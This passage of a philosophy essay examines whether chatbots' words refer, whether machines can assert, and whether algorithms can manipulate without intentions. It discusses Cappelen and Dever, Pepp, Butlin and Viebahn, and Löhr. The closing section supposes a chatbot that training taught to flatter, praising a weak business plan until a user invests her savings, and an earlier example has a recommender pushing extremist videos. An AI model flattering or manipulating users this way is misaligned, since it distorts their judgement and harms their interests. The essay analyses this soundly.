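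For Evans, the information consists of something like beliefs, but Cappelen and Dever drop that requirement. Under the principle that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote from the book, a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. So a model's "Peano" refers to Peano if he is the main source of what the training text contains under that name. The model need not believe anything about Peano or intend to defer to anyone.

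Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that most effects do not represent their causes. They think that a system has information about Peano only if it encodes that information, and that a model encodes only which tokens tend to occur together. They are right about the first point, so a causal source is not enough on its own. But they distinguish too sharply between information about tokens and information about Peano. A model may store the fact that Peano was Italian only as a pattern among words, but people wrote those words together because Peano was Italian.

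### Which Muhammad?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use their example of the bank's chatbot and the customer named Muhammad to object to this principle. The principle implies that if no one person is the dominant source of the information the training text associates with that name, the name denotes nobody. If the famous boxer is the dominant source, the name always denotes him, even when the chatbot is giving the customer his credit score.

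Cappelen and Dever can answer part of this. Their principle concerns a set of information, and it allows more than one set for the same spelling. A person who knows three Muhammads keeps what she knows about each of them apart. A model can do something similar, since the surrounding words change its vector for a name just as they do for "bat". Green discusses the same problem with "Aristotle", the name of an ancient philosopher and of a Greek shipping magnate. The name probably refers to the philosopher in a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes, and to the magnate in a sentence about Jackie Onassis. Where the context favours neither, Green accepts that there may be no fact about which man the name refers to, and points out that human speakers are sometimes ambiguous without realising it.

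The bank's customer is a harder case because he may appear nowhere in the training text. If so, he is not the source of any information the model received in training, and the principle does not allow the chatbot's "Muhammad" to denote him. This would be true even if he did not share his name with the boxer or anyone else.

Kripke's chain handles this better, because it can reach the chatbot through the conversation. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name's reference from a user's message, but in most systems the reference lasts only for that conversation, because they do not add messages to their training data. Cappelen and Dever could allow this too, since their principle need not be the only way for a system to denote something, but they would have to count information that arrives after training. They would presumably have to count it for SmartCredit as well, if Lucie is a new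 applicant.

### What Cappelen and Dever say now

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, claim much more strongly that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from observations of what it does, such as answering questions, and add "holistic network assumptions", which link one mental capacity to others: answering implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. They conclude that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

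If Cappelen and Dever are right, a model could meet Kripke's condition, because it could have the intention the condition requires. But a sceptic can reject their first step, that ChatGPT answers questions in the sense that implies knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model continues a sequence of tokens without knowing that the sequence contains a question. Someone who agrees with them will say only that ChatGPT produces text people can use as an answer.

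Cappelen and Dever remain externalists. Cappelen's web page *Philosophy of AI* lists their paper "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs" as a contribution to *Communicating with AI*, an open-access collection that he edited with Rachel Sterken and that Oxford University Press scheduled for September 2026. Hattiangadi and Schoubye wrote their paper for the same volume. The manifesto's title fits what they call Cappelen and Dever's "pure" externalism, the view that only causal relations to the environment determine meaning. Cappelen has also questioned the role of deference in human language, in "Reference without Deference" (2024), written with Max Deutsch.

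### How the two accounts differ from Pepp's

Mandelkern and Linzen hold that what a name refers to depends on where the name came from, while Cappelen and Dever (2021) hold that it depends on where the information came from. These sources are usually the same, but they may differ in Luke's sentence. The name came from Peano, while the claim about a proof in 1931 goes back to something Gödel did. If a model had learned only that sentence, Cappelen and Dever's principle might make its "Peano" refer to Gödel, which seems wrong. A real training text contains so much else about Peano that the problem would disappear. In her talk, Pepp appeals to the language itself, in which "Peano" already stands for Peano. That gives the right result here, but millions of people are named "Muhammad", so she too needs something in the conversation to determine which one the name refers to.

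The accounts also differ on intentions. Pepp holds, as Cappelen and Dever did in 2021, that a model's words can refer without any intention on the model's part. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the thick requirement but not the thin one. They can therefore accept Kripke's condition as he wrote it, but they may need another argument if models turn out to lack even thin intentions.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave the theory of human language unchanged, but Cappelen and Dever have to change it a lot, since a theory that doesn't rely on human features has to work for humans too. Their theory can handle some cases that seemed to require intentions. For example, once Kripke has named his aardvark "Napoleon", what he associates with that use of the name comes from the animal and not from the Emperor, so the principle gives the right referent without mentioning what he intended. Pepp keeps a role for beliefs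 and intentions in human meaning but not in machine meaning, so she has to accept two sources of meaning where Cappelen and Dever need one. But she can say that a person's words mean what they do partly because of what that person thinks, even when a chatbot produces the same sentence and its words refer to the same things.

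## Whether a machine can assert or manipulate without intentions

Even if a chatbot's "Madrid" refers to the city and its sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true, that doesn't mean anyone has told the user anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The words refer and the sentence is true, but the speaker has not asserted it. Similarly, someone who says "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the embassy must be there" uses a true sentence about Madrid without asserting it.

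To assert something is to put it forward as true, and hearers can normally hold the asserter to account for it. Theories of reference do not cover this act. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model may refer successfully and still produce falsehoods, and turns to assertion and commitment instead. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks the dispute over stochastic parrots conflates separate questions about meaning and agency. The microphone case is a good reason to separate them. But the person testing the microphone has intentions, so the case does not settle whether something without any could assert.

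### Pepp on asserting and lying

Pepp's work on assertion is mostly about lying. In a chapter she had drafted by 2016, *Assertion, Lying, and Untruthfully Implicating*, she imagines Gloria, who has lost her job after a personality clash and does not want to worry her father. If Gloria tells him "I still have a job, don't worry", she lies. She could mislead him just as well by saying, truthfully, that the company made a lot of cuts but they didn't affect her.

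Pepp works with a definition on which lying is asserting something one believes to be false. This requires a fairly robust notion of assertion, because actors and people being ironic say things they believe to be false without lying. On some accounts, a speaker who asserts something in this robust sense guarantees it, and so takes on responsibility for its truth. Jonathan Adler points out that we can fairly ask someone who asserts something how she knows it, and thinks we cannot ask this of someone who only implied it. Pepp doubts that responsibility separates asserting from implying so neatly, since a person who seriously implies something may become responsible for it too.

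Pepp (2022) returned to the subject in *What Is the Commitment in Lying*, a reply to the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn. He holds that liars commit themselves to something that people who merely mislead do not. On his account, this commitment is a responsibility to justify one's knowledge, and whether a speaker has it depends on whether they could consistently dismiss a challenge to justify that knowledge. Pepp objects that whether they could consistently dismiss the challenge depends on whether they had the responsibility in the first place.

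These papers are about people and do not address whether a chatbot can assert. Pepp's view that a chatbot's words have meaning does not settle the question either, because the words in the microphone test also have meaning. Still, her objection to Viebahn suggests that anyone who says chatbots cannot assert because they cannot be responsible for their output needs to explain what that responsibility consists in.

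### What a chatbot would need in order to assert

In *AI assertion* (2025), Viebahn and Patrick Butlin have since set two requirements for a machine to assert something. First, its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. A network trained only to predict text does not meet this requirement, but one that developers have trained further for correctness may. Second, the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it, and Butlin and Viebahn think that current models fail this requirement.

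Williams and Bayne explain that a sanction in this sense has three parts: people track the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's record, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that nothing is bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. To have interests, it would probably need to be conscious or to care about something.

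Butlin and Viebahn use an imagined thermometer to argue that a system needs interests to make assertions. The thermometer has a button for reporting wrong readings, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the thermometer also can't defend or explain a reading, and that may be why we don't count it as an asserter. A better test would be a system that can defend and explain what it says but has no interests. If Butlin and Viebahn are right about interests, today's chatbots are such systems, but whether chatbots assert is the point in dispute.

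Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, sets a higher standard for assertion, and admits that this is partly a choice of terminology. Almotahari reserves the term for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes well. The speaker gives her word because she wants to get things right for the hearer. Almotahari calls this attitude "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act on that decision. Liars can still assert, because they exploit the same practice by seeming to do their part in it.

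Almotahari argues indirectly that models lack discursive respect. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who has respect for you is entitled to yours. You owe a friend an apology or an explanation if you walk away while they are in mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is producing an answer. If the chatbot had discursive respect for you, you would owe it some in return, so it must have none. Almotahari suggests that we owe models nothing because they are not vulnerable in the right way, since a snub cannot make a present-day model feel small as it can a person.

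That explanation weakens the argument. If we owe a chatbot nothing because a snub cannot harm it, then our freedom to close the tab shows only that it is not vulnerable, not how it weighs users' goals. A system could give those goals their proper weight even if nobody could wrong it. Almotahari would say that this isn't respect, since respect in a joint activity creates an obligation to return it. But Almotahari already allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a toddler who owes none back, because the adult is a caretaker. It is not obvious why a similar exception couldn't apply to machines.

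Almotahari also uses the conclusion against Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument that models' words refer depends on models belonging to a linguistic community. Almotahari argues that models are not members because members can speak cooperatively with one another and models can't. This requirement is too strict. By Almotahari's own account, very young children can't hold cooperative conversations of this kind either, and their words refer.

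Williams and Bayne take a middle position, modeled on how young children speak. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!" She may only partly understand the word, and she has little grasp of what her parents know or of the norms for telling people things. It seems wrong to say either that she has asserted that she went to the zoo or that she has done nothing like asserting it. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and think current chatbots do it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses from children. Chatbots defend and retract their outputs much as asserters do, and they seem to switch between stating facts and telling stories.

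They also cite evidence from inside models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two models from Meta's LLaMA family that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Todd and colleagues found internal states that stand for tasks, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt a task by changing them. The findings about truth are fair evidence of something like belief, but those about tasks are weaker evidence of the intentions that matter for assertion. A state that triggers translation guides what the model does, but it need not be aimed at making a particular user believe anything.

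Mitchell Green and J. G. Michel object that asserting does not come in degrees, any more than promising or betting does. Williams and Bayne's reply is good for abilities, which children plainly acquire gradually, but it works less well for commitments. When a user acts on a false answer, we want to know whether anyone gave their word that it was true, and hearing that someone "partly" did does not tell us much.

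### Commitments that nobody answers for

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks often nobody can answer for what a chatbot outputs. Someone who tells a friend that a bank opens on Sundays owes it to that friend in particular to be right, and the friend can complain if the bank is closed. Promises work the same way. A chatbot produces sentences that look like assertions and promises, but there may be no one to complain to if they are false or broken.

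The usual solution is to treat the chatbot as a proxy. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but the request is her father's. Löhr accepts this view for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology.

Löhr then imagines a later version, Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning in its owner's home. You tell it to turn on the oven at six, but it doesn't, and your food is cold when you get home. Amazon never promised to heat your food, and its engineers could neither predict nor control what the device would do. Nor does the failure count as a defect, because the manual warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned. If the device tells you that the sun is shining when it is raining, Amazon has not made a false statement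 about the weather. Williams and Bayne raise a related problem for chatbots in general, which is that nobody plays the father's part because no person decides on each output.

Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility so that some chatbots can bear it, the option Löhr prefers, or say that chatbots don't speak, which leaves us with no language to describe what they do.

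The second option is not as bad as Löhr suggests. If a chatbot's words can refer without its intending anything, we can say that it produced a false sentence about the weather, that the user relied on it, and that nobody asserted it. That description is adequate, and we can still ask whether the company took enough care. The gap is also narrower for systems that don't keep learning from their users, because a company can test the same model it sells. The company still cannot foresee every answer, so there will be some false sentences for which it owes users better testing, even though nobody vouched for their truth.

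### Manipulation without a manipulator's intention

People more readily accuse machines of manipulating than of lying. Pepp discusses the charge of manipulation in "Manipulative Machines", a chapter she wrote with Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson for *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). The chapter starts from worries about a superintelligence that only answers questions, but it also covers ordinary advertising algorithms.

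Sterken, Pepp and Michaelson later summarised the argument in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog. They write that most philosophers who work on manipulation think it requires an intention, conscious or not, to get the target to do something. On this view, the manipulator must also show too little concern for the target as an agent.

Their main example is an imagined engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The algorithm measures interest by how long people watch and what they click on. After some training, it shows Americans of all kinds extremist videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. Something seems to have manipulated at least the viewers who are repelled, even though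 the engineer had no idea this would happen and the algorithm doesn't seem to intend anything.

One response is to define manipulation without intention, as changing people's beliefs, emotions or desires in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making. The algorithm does that, but so do many things that manipulate nobody. For example, Daniel is three months sober and has left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

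Pepp and her co-authors therefore add that a feature or behaviour that tends to bypass people's reasoning counts as manipulation only if it is there partly because it tends to do so. The Instagram algorithm shows extremist videos partly because they keep people watching more than they would rationally choose to. But the effect of the stranger's looks on Daniel plays no part in why the stranger has them.

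A variation on Daniel's case supports the condition. Suppose a bar uses software that gives the most shifts to whichever staff sell the most drinks, and the stranger works there every night because Daniel and others like him keep ordering. Nobody at the bar knows why sales are up. It is now much more natural to say that Daniel is being manipulated, though by the software and not the bartender.

The condition is only necessary, and it would be implausible as a sufficient one. Newborn babies' crying makes it hard for their parents to think about anything else, and presumably they cry partly because it has that effect, but few people would say that they manipulate their parents. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, which defends a related view, also explains manipulation by a function of affecting other people. But its example of an influence with such a function is someone shouting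 "Hold the door!", which is not manipulative. An account of this kind needs to explain what is wrong with the influence as well as why it occurs.

The chapter considers three approaches to machine manipulation. A conservative approach makes small changes to existing theories that define manipulation by its influence. On a dismissive approach, it doesn't much matter whether machines literally manipulate, as long as describing them this way helps us make sense of our dealings with them. The authors tentatively favour an ameliorative approach, which would change the concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines.

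Sterken, Pepp and Michaelson have partly practical reasons for revising the concept. Algorithms like the imagined one threaten people's autonomy and well-being, and we want to prevent the harm and know who is responsible for it. If manipulation requires an intention, an investigator who finds that no engineer intended to manipulate anyone has to conclude that no manipulation took place. With the revised concept, they can call the algorithm itself the manipulator and expect companies to take precautions before releasing it.

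Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, agrees that the standard concept fits badly, because there is often no manipulative intention or attitude behind what an algorithm shows people. But Graff concludes that manipulation is the wrong accusation. Graff has a point, since calling someone a manipulator normally blames them, and nobody can sensibly blame a recommendation algorithm. Pepp and her co-authors can accept that and blame the company for carelessness. The drawback is that their proposal then separates the manipulator from the party at fault.

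### A chatbot that flatters

The condition can also be applied to a chatbot that flatters its users, though Pepp and her co-authors don't give such an example. Suppose that during training a chatbot produces two assessments of a weak business plan. Both make the same criticisms, but one opens by calling the plan brilliant. Raters prefer that one, so training makes similar praise more likely. Later, a user reads that her own plan is brilliant and puts her savings into it.

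Nobody has to have intended this. The developers wanted helpful answers, and the raters were only choosing the answer they thought better. Stone and Stojnić point out that such training tracks the average preferences of raters, which counts against the chatbot's having an intention directed at this user. The praise can still be manipulative under the revised concept, because manipulation then depends only on why the praise is there. It could manipulate her even if the chatbot has asserted nothing, provided she takes it seriously.

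Whether the condition is met depends on why the raters preferred the praise. If they thought a kind tone suits a nervous beginner, they made a reasonable judgement and the praise did not bypass their reasoning. If the praise made them think the assessment was more accurate than it was, then training made such praise more common because it distorts people's judgement, and the condition is met. The training relied on the raters' reactions and not this user's, but that matters little as long as the praise tends to affect both in the same way.

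The praise might also have come from imitating human writing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that systems can learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it, and that developers often train them to imitate human data. People often flatter each other in writing, so a chatbot that had only copied them would flatter because flattery is common. It is less clear that this meets the condition. One could say that flattery is common because it works on people, but then almost any persuasive habit in the training text would qualify.

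*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards politeness to users without regard to truth. The argument is philosophical, and the paper doesn't measure how often chatbots flatter or why. A developer could get better evidence by showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in the praise and asking them to rate each answer's accuracy. If the praise raises the accuracy scores, and flattery becomes more common after training on those raters' preferences, the chatbot probably meets the condition.
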